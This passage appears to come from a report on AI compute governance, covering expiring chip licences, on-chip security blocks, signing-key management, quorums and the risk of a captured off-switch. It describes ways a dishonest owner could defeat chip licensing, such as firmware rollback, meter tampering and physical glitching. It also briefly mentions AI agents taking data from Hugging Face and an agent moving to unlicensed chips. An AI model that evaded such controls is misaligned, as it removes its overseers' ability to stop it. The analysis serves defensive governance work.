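Suppose an authoriser issues 72-hour licences and renews them every 24 hours, with each new licence replacing the old one. At noon on Monday, a chip receives a licence that lasts until noon on Thursday. At 12:01, the authoriser learns that the chip is being used in a cyberattack and decides not to renew. The chip keeps running until noon on Thursday, almost 72 hours later. If the authoriser had made this decision just before Tuesday's renewal, the chip would have had about 48 hours left.

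The same interval protects an honest owner when the authoriser's own systems fail. The worst time for a failure is just before Tuesday's renewal, and even then the chip runs for another 48 hours, so the authoriser always has at least that long to repair the fault before any chip stops.

If licences last one hour and are renewed every 20 minutes, a device stops within 60 minutes of the authoriser deciding not to renew its licence. But if a fault prevents renewals, the authoriser may have only 40 minutes to repair it before devices start to stop. A fault at night, while the authoriser's only engineer is asleep, could stop thousands of chips before morning.

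| Licence length | Renewed every | Longest run after a decision to refuse | Authoriser failure that every chip survives | Renewals a day for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours | 10,000 |
| 72 hours | 1 hour | 72 hours | 71 hours | 240,000 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 720,000 |

If the authoriser refuses to renew a licence, the chip can keep running for at most the length of that licence. If the authoriser fails, every chip can keep running through an outage no longer than the licence length minus the time between renewals. Renewing more often therefore protects owners against longer outages without delaying an intended stop, although the authoriser has to sign more licences. But no schedule can make a chip stop within an hour of a refusal and also keep it running for a day without its authoriser.

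A 72-hour licence expires too slowly to stop many AI incidents. If OpenAI had refused to renew one when its agents first took data from Hugging Face, the chips might have kept running until after the intrusion was over. A one-hour licence would have ended the attack sooner, but only if somebody had noticed it in time.

An operator can use both a stop command and an expiring licence. The command shuts the server down quickly, and if an attacker blocks it, the server still stops when its licence runs out. The right licence length depends on what the server is used for. One-hour licences make sense for an internal test of a dangerous model, while a service that hospitals rely on should have much longer ones.

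### A version for existing chips

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing system that chip makers could install on existing AI chips through a firmware update. It is mainly meant to make stolen and smuggled chips useless, but a regulator could also use it in an emergency by issuing no new licences.

Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number, an allowance and the regulator's signature. The allowance is the number of clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock, that the chip may run. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they roughly track how long the chip has run. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 7.7 days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second.

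When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware is genuine, then searches its memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher number than any licence it has already used, and carries a valid signature. The chip records the number, adds the licence's allowance of cycles to its meter and starts work. The meter falls with every cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and searches for another licence. If it finds none, it requests one and stays halted while it waits.

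The rising licence number does the same job as the counter on a signed stop command, so it must be stored in memory that the owner can't reset. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore. He thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and blew one for each licence, every licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of use, so refusing a new licence might take 18 days to stop the device. One-hour licences renewed every 20 minutes would need more than 131,000 fuses over the same period. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes sending the regulator a request containing fresh random data at each start.

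An owner could also stockpile licences. Suppose a regulator issues one week-long licence every week, and the owner leaves the chip off every other week. After a year the owner has 26 unused licences, enough to run the chip for six months after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after attestation shows that the chip has used the earlier ones.

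Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He inferred from NVIDIA's public documents that its H100 AI chip already had the main security features required, but he could not tell how much secure memory it had to spare. He accepted that a firmware system would remain vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

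The 2025 design is meant to resist those physical attacks. Petrie would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip instead of using one check in firmware. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as sending data left or right. If the block has no allowance, that function stops working and the chip's results become useless.

To get an allowance, a block generates a random nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls with each operation. Whoever relays these messages doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the most an owner or intruder can do is delay or lose the licence.

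The block checks signatures with a public key that the manufacturer builds into the circuit. The check takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie uses the same percentage for the share of the chip's area.

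A random nonce could in principle repeat, which would let the owner reuse an old licence. Petrie's footnote on this risk contains an arithmetic error. He assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years. That makes 3.65 × 10^12 licences, but the footnote gives 36 × 10^12. The printed total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip, so he may have changed one figure without updating the other.

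His conclusion still holds, because a 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 10^-26 with the corrected total and 10^-25 with the printed one. The chance that any two of the 3.65 trillion nonces match is still only about 2 in 100 trillion. The main danger is a faulty or sabotaged random number generator, which could repeat a nonce much sooner. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a stored counter instead.

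Having many blocks makes the chip hard to unlock. Suppose an attacker has a method that works on 99% of blocks, and a failed attempt leaves a block locked for good. If the attempts are independent, the chance of unlocking all 1,000 blocks is about 0.004%. But having more blocks also makes a false stop more likely. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a year, and one broken block made the chip unusable, about 1% of chips would fail every year. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

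### Allowances that add up and restarts that erase them

In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. Each licence adds a set amount, each operation subtracts one, and the block halts its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

Unused allowances can build up because a new licence adds to the old allowance instead of replacing it. Suppose each licence allows 72 hours of full-speed work and the authoriser issues one every 24 hours. A chip that runs constantly at full speed gains 72 hours a day and uses 24. After 30 days it has 1,440 unused hours, so it could run for another 60 days after the authoriser refused to issue a new licence. An idle chip would build up its reserve even faster.

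The simplest solution is a ceiling on the stored allowance. If no block could hold more than 72 hours' worth, each renewal would only refill it, and the figures in the table would apply again to a chip working at full speed. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, includes a similar limit, a maximum built into the chip that no single licence could exceed. The ceiling here would have to apply to the stored total as well, because otherwise an owner could accumulate many small licences.

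The other consequence is that every restart needs a new licence. A chip with 48 hours in reserve loses all of it if the power fails for a second, and it can't work again until the authoriser issues another licence. The reserve therefore protects the chip against a failure of the authoriser only while the chip has power. An intruder who controlled a server's BMC and could block new licences could disable the server's chips by restarting it, without waiting for their licences to expire.

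Recovery from a large power cut could also be slow. Ten thousand chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 100 million licences at once. An authoriser signing 20,000 a second would take about 83 minutes. Designers might shorten this by letting one signature cover many nonces, but each block would then need a way to confirm that its nonce was included.

The same rule can help an operator keep a server stopped. If the operator cuts the power and the authoriser then issues no new licences, an intruder with the BMC's password can switch the server back on but can't make its AI chips work. This stop is quick and lasting, provided that the BMC obeys the command to cut the power or somebody unplugs the server.

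Keeping the allowance through a power cut would remove the restart problem, but the owner might then copy the memory while the allowance was full and restore the copy whenever the allowance ran low. In his 2024 paper, Petrie notes that a chip could prevent this only with memory that it can rewrite but outsiders can't. Until chips have such memory, an operator of licensed chips needs reliable backup power and more than one route to the authoriser.

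### What a dishonest owner could try

The owner of a licensed chip can have months of physical access to it, unlike an attacker who has to break in over a network. Petrie's design is meant to stop an opponent, such as a secret project with a billion dollars to spend, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. He doesn't claim that it would protect every chip from an owner with that much access.

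The easiest way to defeat licensing in firmware is to reinstall an older, properly signed release that doesn't have it. A minimum version number stored in the chip prevents this, but someone has to raise the number after every update and confirm that it has changed. Otherwise, a single flawed release could let owners permanently bypass the licence on any chip that still accepts it.

The owner might also tamper with the meter. Petrie suggests measuring use in several ways and cancelling the remaining allowance if the readings disagree. A faulty sensor would then cause a false stop for an honest owner, so the readings would have to differ by more than ordinary faults could explain before the allowance was cancelled.

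The owner could attack the embedded version by looking for computations that avoid every security block. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout and making sure that several blocks control every route. The owner could instead try to make a block skip its check by disturbing the chip's voltage or aiming a laser at it, or try to rewire the circuits with an ion beam. Both approaches are laborious because there are many blocks. The circuits on advanced chips are also too small for most common editing tools, and designers can place the security transistors so close to the essential ones that a clumsy edit would ruin the chip.

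Many blocks offer no protection if they all share one flaw, so Petrie would mix several designs on each chip. Some would use signature methods that a future quantum computer couldn't break. Others would hold a secret key shared with the authoriser. A few would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits from which the block requests a different selection each time. A saboteur at the manufacturer could still weaken every design, so inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the plans.

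The licence-signing key needs protection from theft and loss. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy of the key were destroyed, all the chips would eventually stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring a quorum of independent parties to approve each use of the key. Because the manufacturer builds the matching public key into the circuit, nobody can later make a chip reject licences signed with a stolen key. He therefore recommends different keys for different batches, so that the theft of one key affects only some of the chips.

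Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, is less confident that the blocks can be so small. Designers would need extra circuits to detect glitches and to stop attackers learning secrets from the chip's power use. Judging by experience with smartcards and payment terminals, he considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit for all this. Larger blocks might still be acceptable. Blocks five times as large would together take up 2.5% of an H100's transistors, although they would be harder to fit around its other circuits.

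Ansari judges the risk by the kind of attacker. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can address. Well-funded groups could also attempt some physical attacks. A government laboratory could probably defeat an individual chip, but Ansari thinks editing thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state. He is more worried about sabotage during manufacturing. He concludes that protection need only make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and leave traces that inspectors can find if a government cheats.

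Another design would put all enforcement in one processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Manufacturers could protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who broke into it would defeat the whole system. All the chip's data would have to pass through that processor, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

### What engineers have built so far

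Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. The table gives his ratings for the ones closest to an operating licence.

| Mechanism | Rating | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing rules enforced through companies' reports | Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist |
| Licence checks that build on existing commercial security hardware | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
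| On-chip meters, embedded off-switches and licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it |

As far as the public literature shows, therefore, neither of Petrie's designs has been built. Ansari based his ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so he could have missed a private prototype at a chip company. Some of the parts already exist. The H100 can check its firmware at start-up, sign statements about itself and count its operations. But its counters are accessible through firmware and were meant for finding faults, so a determined owner could probably interfere with them.

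The closest design work on a switch inside the chip concerns a stop command, not a licence. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested an authenticated stop command in circuit-design code for two GPU platforms.

Even a successful prototype would take years to matter. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the feature, a total of five and a half to eight years. Older chips would keep running without licences, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that they would make up a significant share of the world's computing power during the transition. An AI agent that lost its licensed chips could move to older ones if it had access to them.

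NVIDIA already uses a much weaker form of licensing on its data-centre GPUs. It sells software that lets several users share a GPU for virtual desktops and workstations, and each virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) obtains a licence over the network when it starts. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, if the machine can't get a licence, the GPU still works at full capability at first. After 20 minutes the software slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs, and after 24 hours CUDA stops working. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* adds that the restrictions end once the machine gets a licence.

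NVIDIA does the reverse of Petrie's rule that a chip starts with no allowance. It wants to collect fees without interrupting paying customers, so it gives them time to fix a problem. Under the published rule, the 20 minutes begin when the virtual machine starts, so a user who restarted it often enough might avoid the slowdown. For some uses, NVIDIA relies on the customer's contract instead of enforcing the licence by technical means. These measures wouldn't hold back a rogue agent for long, but they show that data centres can operate GPUs that depend on a licence server.

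Ordinary faults can also interrupt a licence. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software Documentation* lists known problems in which a machine fails to obtain one because a reply takes too long, a proxy server interferes, or someone has upgraded the machine's driver. If the GPU starts at full capability, an administrator has some time to fix the fault. If it started at zero, it would do no work until the fault was fixed.

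Intel's On Demand service let customers pay to unlock extra features on server processors, either once or according to use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the project's public code was archived in November 2025 and that Intel was quietly ending the programme. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the feature was unpopular and is missing from Intel's Xeon 6 processors. RAND's description of the service as commercially viable, which Ansari repeats, is therefore out of date. The service's failure is little evidence about whether chips can enforce licences, but it suggests that customers will resist them unless they get something in return. Petrie's proposed incentive is permission to sell chips to buyers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

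### The day the Chromecasts stopped

In March 2025, many owners of Google's Chromecast, a small device that plays online video on a television, saw an "untrusted device" error because a certificate that Google had issued for the devices had expired after ten years. *Chromecast certificate outage is the tip of the iceberg* (McAllister, 2025) reports that official Google apps stopped working with the devices, which left them largely unusable, and that Google had told owners of the second-generation model it was working on a fix. McAllister works for DigiCert, which sells certificates and would benefit if manufacturers managed them more carefully, but the outage itself isn't in doubt.

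Roku, which makes similar devices, had the same kind of trouble when several channels suddenly stopped working. TechRadar's *Your smart home devices could all be about to stop working* reports that Roku blamed an expired certificate and asked affected customers to update their devices manually.

The Chromecast's certificate proved the device's identity to other software, and Google hadn't intended it as an off-switch. But when it expired, the effect was the same as if nobody had renewed an operating licence, even though the hardware still worked and no attacker was involved.

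The Chromecast case suggests that a very long licence is not the best protection against a false stop. Staff may leave and records may go missing before a ten-year permission runs out, and when it does, every device that depends on it can fail on the same day. An AI operator can avoid such a simultaneous failure by spreading renewals across the day. If chips renew 72-hour licences every 24 hours, a failure of the authoriser would stop the first chips after about 48 hours and the last after 72.

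Frequent renewal also shows whether the system still works. A ten-year certificate tests the renewal process once a decade, when the people who set it up may have left. A chip that renews every 24 hours tests it daily, and if one renewal fails, the operator still has 48 hours to find out why.

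## Who should hold the keys, and how?

A valid signature on a stop command or an operating licence proves only that somebody used the authoriser's private key. The authoriser has to keep that key from thieves for years and still be able to use it quickly. Organisations that sign software and website certificates have the same problem. IANA, which oversees the internet's names and addresses, publishes in unusual detail how it manages the root key of DNSSEC, a system that lets computers check that the address they receive for a website is genuine. Every check ultimately relies on the root key.

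### From generation to destruction

A private key starts as a random number, and guards and safes can't protect it if an attacker can guess that number. On 30 April 2025 eMudhra, an Indian company that sold website certificates, generated a batch of signing keys. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that a faulty script produced a second, weaker set with similar labels, and that staff picked eight of the weak keys by mistake. Each should have been a number of more than 100 digits, but all eight were below 256, and one was 4. Anyone could recover them from the public certificates in under a second. Nobody reported this for 17 months, until an outside researcher ran a check. eMudhra says the eight never issued a certificate to a customer, and no misuse is known. Even so, its board decided to leave the global website-certificate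 business, according to The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*.

An AI authoriser could make the same mistake in front of witnesses, because they would see the script run but not the number. Before any server trusts a new public key, a second team using its own software should test the key for known weaknesses and confirm that it matches the one generated at the ceremony.

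The private key then goes into storage. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires staff to keep the root key in an HSM that meets a US government security standard. The key may leave the HSM only in encrypted form, for backup or transfer to another IANA site. IANA makes two backups for each site and doesn't put a new key into use until all of them have arrived. If anyone loses track of a backup on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Abandoning a key at that stage causes little disruption, because no computer relies on it yet.

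Authorisers replace keys from time to time, partly because the equipment ages. ICANN, IANA's parent organisation, says it needed a new root key because it was moving to new HSMs. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that the key was first published on 11 January 2025 and began signing on 11 October 2026. The interval gave resolvers, the computers that look up addresses, time to start trusting it. A resolver that updates itself accepts a new root key only if the old one has signed it and the resolver has seen it for at least 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that someone who slipped in a false key would have to keep control for more than a month before resolvers trusted it.

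In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers supplying data had accepted the new key. It declared the change complete in October but was still investigating reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. If 95% of a fleet of 10,000 AI servers had accepted a new key, the other 500 would reject a stop command signed with it. Under licensing, the same 500 would reject their new licences and eventually stop. The operator should keep the old key valid until every server has confirmed the new one, unless somebody has stolen the old key.

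Revoking a key ends trust in it before it expires. Chrome and Firefox blocked eMudhra's weak keys on the day of the report, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. But apps, servers and devices that don't receive revocation updates may still trust them. A BMC that rarely gets updates could likewise keep trusting a revoked key.

Finally, the authoriser destroys the old key. IANA retains a replaced root key for 30 days, destroys it at the next ceremony at each site and forbids archive copies. A forgotten copy could still command a server that had been in storage since before the change. Unused keys need guarding too. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* describes stricter "cradle-to-grave" monitoring of "parked" keys, which certificate companies generate for future use. An emergency stop key kept in a safe for years should get the same monitoring.

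### Why the root key stays offline

An authoriser can reduce the risk of theft by using its most important key, the root key, very rarely. Each server stores the public half of this key. At a ceremony, the authoriser uses the root key to sign a certificate that might, for example, allow a second key to sign stop commands for one cluster until the end of March. Staff use the second key for daily work, and the server checks both the command and the certificate.

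If a thief steals the daily key, the authoriser revokes it and uses the root key to certify a replacement, so nobody has to change the root key stored in the servers. Mozilla replaced a subordinate key this way after someone accidentally put it in a GitHub repository, according to SecurityWeek's *Mozilla Issues New Firefox GPG Key Following Exposure*. The theft of a root key is much harder to repair. Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* reports that eMudhra said the incident had not affected its root keys. Mozilla nevertheless stopped trusting the root that had certified the weak keys, Google announced it would do the same, and eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates.

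The DNSSEC root key signs only the list of keys below it. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that IANA normally holds a signing ceremony once a quarter, which takes two to three hours. The root key is therefore in use for at most about 12 hours a year, while a key used every day may be reachable over the network all year.

An offline root key is too slow for an emergency. IANA's policy, for example, only requires it to be able to hold a key ceremony with 30 days' notice. An AI operator's urgent stop commands must be signed with a daily key, kept in an HSM that staff can reach at any hour. The daily key's certificate should expire after a few weeks or months, so that if the key is stolen, even servers that never receive notice of the theft will eventually reject it.

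### How many holders should have to agree?

A server can enforce a quorum by storing every holder's public key and counting valid signatures. Alternatively, one HSM can hold a single key and sign only after enough holders have inserted their cards. The server then has only one signature to check, but a flaw in the HSM can defeat the quorum.

Secret sharing splits a key among several holders so that only a quorum can rebuild it. For a three-of-five rule, a computer could hide the number 7 in the formula 7 + 2x + x² and give the five holders its values for x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three holders can work out the formula and recover the 7, but two can't, because many formulas of the same kind fit two values. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a type of arithmetic that leaves two holders knowing nothing about the secret. Basic secret sharing suits backups better than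 daily signing, because the key has to be rebuilt in one place before it can be used.

Suppose each of five holders has an independent 2% chance of having their key stolen during a year. If any one holder can sign, the chance that a thief gets at least one key is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If three must sign, the thief needs at least three keys. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance of exactly three thefts is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98². Adding the chances of four and five thefts gives a total of about 0.008%.

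| Approvals needed | Thief can sign | Holders can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | 0.0000003% | 22.6% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise, but whether each column shows the risk of a false stop or a missed one depends on what the keys sign. If they sign stop commands, a thief who gathers enough keys can cause a false stop, while unreachable holders cause a missed one. If they sign licences, the same thief can keep machines running after the authoriser has refused to renew, which is a missed stop, while unreachable holders cause a false stop because no one can renew.

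Holders who refuse to sign also have power. If all five must sign, one stubborn or bribed holder can block a stop command and keep the whole fleet running, or block a licence and shut it down. If k of n holders must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block a signature. With three of five, it takes three people to sign or to block, so neither a thief with one key nor a single objector can decide the outcome.

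Stop commands and licence renewals also differ in how quickly key holders must respond. A holder who misses a call at night will probably answer by morning. That is too late for many stop commands but harmless for a 72-hour licence renewed every 24 hours, which leaves 48 hours to find the missing people. Licence renewals can therefore require a higher quorum. People can't approve 10,000 renewals a day by hand, but they could approve a certificate for an automated licence-signing key every month or so.

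### When the holders fail together

The figures in the table depend on the holders failing independently. If all five use the same model of HSM, one flaw may expose every key. If the chance of this happening in a year is one in 1,000, the risk that a thief can sign under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.008% to about 0.11%, which is 14 times as high. Requiring all five keys hardly helps, because the same flaw would expose all five.

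A shared employer creates a similar problem. An intruder who erased a company's phones and laptops, as at Stryker, could make all its key holders unreachable at once, and a manager could press them all to sign. If three of the five work for the same firm, that firm can meet the quorum alone. Holders in the same country may receive the same court order or lose their telephone network in the same storm. An authoriser should spread its holders across HSM models, employers and places so that no single failure affects three of them.

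The DNSSEC root shows how hard this is to achieve. IANA's policy requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the HSM. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven separate shares. The officers and share holders must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, with the IANA unit that runs the root key, or with Verisign, which operates the daily key. The higher requirement for recovery makes sense because IANA needs to sign every quarter but should rarely need to rebuild that key.

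On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th root KSK ceremony, staff in El Segundo, California, found that a safe holding essential equipment wouldn't open. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock, and IANA held the ceremony about three days late. According to The Register, it was the first delay in ten years. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) notes that IANA could have moved the ceremony to a complete replica facility in Culpeper, Virginia. The officers could do nothing about the safe, so a quorum needs spare equipment as well as spare people.

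Two months later the pandemic kept the officers themselves away. If each of seven officers independently had a 5% chance of being absent, five or more would be missing about once in 166,000 ceremonies. IANA faced that problem by its 41st ceremony. The representatives due to take part lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the United States, but living far apart didn't make their absences independent, because they all had to travel to one of two American buildings.

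The root key's signatures expire, much as operating licences do. Each is valid for at most 21 days, so a ceremony produces a series of them in advance. *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reports that ICANN's board saw this risk if too few people could meet for a ceremony. Without new signatures, parts of the internet could have stopped working in July 2020.

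IANA planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of three and lock away the later ones until they were due. The officers would courier their safe deposit box keys in tamper-evident bags and watch by livestream while ICANN staff stood in for them. An AI authoriser could likewise prepare certificates for future licence-signing keys and release the certificates one at a time.

The plan kept the system available but made it somewhat less secure, since employees would briefly hold keys that IANA normally leaves with outsiders. The livestream and an independent auditor partly made up for this. An attacker might cause an emergency to get past the normal rules, so an authoriser should write and test its emergency procedure beforehand. IANA added the extra signatures to its policy only about two weeks before the ceremony.

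### Insiders and coercion

Most of IANA's controls guard against a dishonest member of its own staff. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) requires two keys to open an officer's deposit box, one held by the officer and one by the ceremony administrator. The administrator can't enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. IANA also publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs of each ceremony, so outsiders can look for irregularities.

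Small exceptions to the script are common in key ceremonies. A crypto officer wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the 57th ceremony was the first without any since the officer's appointment two years earlier. An insider could try to disguise sabotage as a routine exception, so someone outside the team should review every exception.

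An honest holder may also sign under threat. IANA's officers would be poor targets because they don't take their HSM cards home. A kidnapper would get a deposit-box key but would still need the administrator's key, two more officers and a way past fingerprint and retina scanners. IANA's policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the building and the deposit boxes protect the cards.

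People who must stop an AI cluster at night can't work this way. If they can sign from home, a criminal can threaten them there, so their keys should be able to stop machines but not erase disks, replace firmware or certify other keys. The authoriser could also give each holder a duress code, which appears to work normally but silently alerts the other holders. A delay before the command takes effect would give the others time to react, but it would also slow genuine stops.

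### Emergencies at night, and rehearsals

A quorum that works well by day may fail at night. If each holder's chance of being unreachable rises from 5% to 30%, the chance of getting fewer than three of five signatures rises from 0.12% to 16%. Spreading the holders across time zones lowers that risk to 1.6%, if two are asleep with a 30% chance each of missing the call and three are awake with a 5% chance each. Alternatively, the switch could require only two of the five signatures at night. With everyone asleep, that rule would fail 3% of the time, but a thief would need only two keys.

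An operator could also keep a sealed emergency card at the data centre for the shift supervisor. Opening the seal should immediately alert every other key holder, and the card should stop only that site. One dishonest supervisor could then stop the site without good reason, but that is better than leaving it with no working switch. The operator also needs a way to call key holders that doesn't depend on the company's own phones, accounts or network.

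Other steps in a shutdown may take longer than collecting signatures. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff started stopping test runs about five and a half hours after the alert, so another ten minutes for a second signature would have made little difference. A ten-minute delay would matter more if an agent were copying itself to new machines every minute.

Rehearsals test the assumed figures. An operator that calls all five holders once a month, without warning and at different hours, makes 60 calls a year. If each holder is unreachable 5% of the time, about three calls should fail. If nine fail, the true rate is probably nearer 15%, and a three-of-five rule would then fail 2.7% of the time, 23 times the original estimate. The operator should stop a real server each time, because answering the phone doesn't prove that a holder's card still works. Some rehearsals should include a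 request that the holders ought to refuse, to see whether they check what they sign.

Backups also need regular checks. IANA makes its recovery-share holders prove once a year that they still have their shares. Recovery requires any five of the seven shares, so IANA can lose two but not three. Without the yearly check, it might not discover a third loss until a fire had destroyed the HSMs and it needed the shares.

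### Owner, vendor, regulator or a mixed group

Petrie does not specify who should authorise AI chips but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities. An owner or a vendor could also hold the keys. The table compares these options only on security and speed.

| Key holder | Security | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A theft affects only that owner's machines, but one break-in may reach both the keys and the management console. A small firm may guard keys poorly. | Fastest if its own staff are on duty |
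| Vendor | Already guards firmware-signing keys, but one theft could affect every customer. | Slower, because it must first confirm who is asking |
| Regulator | Can keep keys away from the company's network and staff, but one theft could affect many companies. | Probably slowest for a first stop, unless it has technical staff on duty at night |
| Mixed group | Resists one thief, one dishonest insider or one captured organisation if its members are truly separate. | Depends on the slowest member needed for the quorum |

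For stop commands, it makes most sense for the owner, or an operator acting for it, to hold the daily keys and for a mixed group to hold the offline root key. The people nearest the machines can then act within minutes, and an intruder who steals their keys still can't certify new ones. If the mixed group had to approve every urgent stop, each one would have to wait for the group's slowest member to respond.

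Licences meant to restrain a dishonest owner need someone else to hold the keys, because an owner with the keys could renew its own licences. A vendor or regulator could run the automated licence-signing key, which the mixed group would authorise with certificates lasting a month or two. The group would have to meet well before each certificate ran out, since a late meeting could stop every chip that depended on that certificate.

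## How can the damage be limited if the switch is captured?

A quorum makes an off-switch harder to steal, but a thief may still collect enough keys or take over the console that uses them. The operator then wants to limit how many machines the thief can stop, and to be able to restart them. In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), Anderson and Fuloria studied this problem for electricity meters and found a weakness in nearly every remedy they considered.

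### How a blackout becomes permanent

In the worst case, the attacker switches off a country's meters and changes their keys. If the attacker only switched them off, the supplier could restore the supply as soon as it regained the control centre, but once the keys have changed, the meters reject everything the supplier sends.

Anderson and Fuloria expected some people to die of cold or from failed medical equipment, and others to electrocute themselves while connecting jump leads across dead meters. Their 2011 survey, *Smart meter security*, estimated that contractors might need a year or more to visit every house and rekey or replace the meter. South African utilities had already made a smaller repair of this kind, replacing 55,000 prepayment meters because of a design fault. Customers in Soweto had noticed that the meters jumped to maximum credit when the voltage fell to between 160 and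 180 volts, and they began throwing chains over the power lines to lower it.

The simplest remedy is not to install the switch. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, announced the 2010 paper and questioned whether the government should let energy companies have one. The companies wanted it mainly to avoid going to court over unpaid bills, so they could have managed without it. An AI operator without an off-switch, however, would have no quick way to stop a server that was attacking somebody.

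### The remedies and their weaknesses

Under shared control, each meter would store the public keys of all six large British suppliers. If a thief stole one supplier's key, that supplier's customers could register with another supplier, which would take over their meters with a signed message. A supplier whose key was stolen would lose customers, so each supplier would have a strong reason to guard its key.

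A thief with any one of the six suppliers' keys could also send a takeover message to all the other suppliers' meters. If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of losing its key in a year, the chance that a thief could take over a given home's meter rises from 1% to 5.9%. Anderson and Fuloria therefore considered requiring two suppliers, or a supplier and the regulator, to approve each takeover.

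The regulator could also keep its key in equipment that normally approves only a few thousand takeovers a day. This cap would slow a thief, but also a rescue. In the paper's example, the supplier that loses its key has four million customers. At 4,000 takeovers a day, moving them all to other suppliers would take 1,000 days.

A supplier with a backup key wouldn't need its competitors' help. Microsoft builds two public keys into Windows and keeps the private half of the second in a vault, so that it can override the first key if somebody steals it. This works against a thief who broke in once and left, but it may not work against one who works at the supplier and can steal the replacement key too.

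Somebody also has to certify the keys of new suppliers and cancel those of failed ones. Existing suppliers would probably delay if they had this job, because they have no commercial reason to admit a competitor. The regulator could hold the root key instead, or the meter's vendor could, since it already needs a key in each meter for software updates. Either way, anyone who stole the root key could certify false keys for every supplier.

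Anderson and Fuloria suggested giving each vendor a main key and a different backup key for each country. A bank vault might hold the backup, and the regulator would have to ask a court to release it. They accepted that this chain of backups has to end somewhere and doubted that vendors or regulators would want the legal liability that comes with the keys.

Their fourteen-day notice period has a different weakness. In a power shortage, suppliers may need to cut homes off without notice, and an attacker would use the command that lets them do so. They proposed that suppliers raise the price instead, for instance from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours. Households with batteries would switch to them but could still draw on the grid if the batteries failed.

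An attacker who captured the pricing command could run up bills but couldn't directly cut anyone off. However, as the paper points out, a very high price would quickly use up a prepayment customer's credit. At 150p per kilowatt-hour, £20 of credit buys about 13 kilowatt-hours, but at £20 it buys only one. The meter would need a maximum price that no remote command could change.

Many prepayment meters have a red button that releases about 20 kilowatt-hours after the credit runs out. That could power a home that uses 8 kilowatt-hours a day for two and a half days, which gives the supplier time to respond to an attack. An unlimited button would help people steal electricity, but with this limit a customer who refuses to pay gains very little.

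### How high should a daily cap be?

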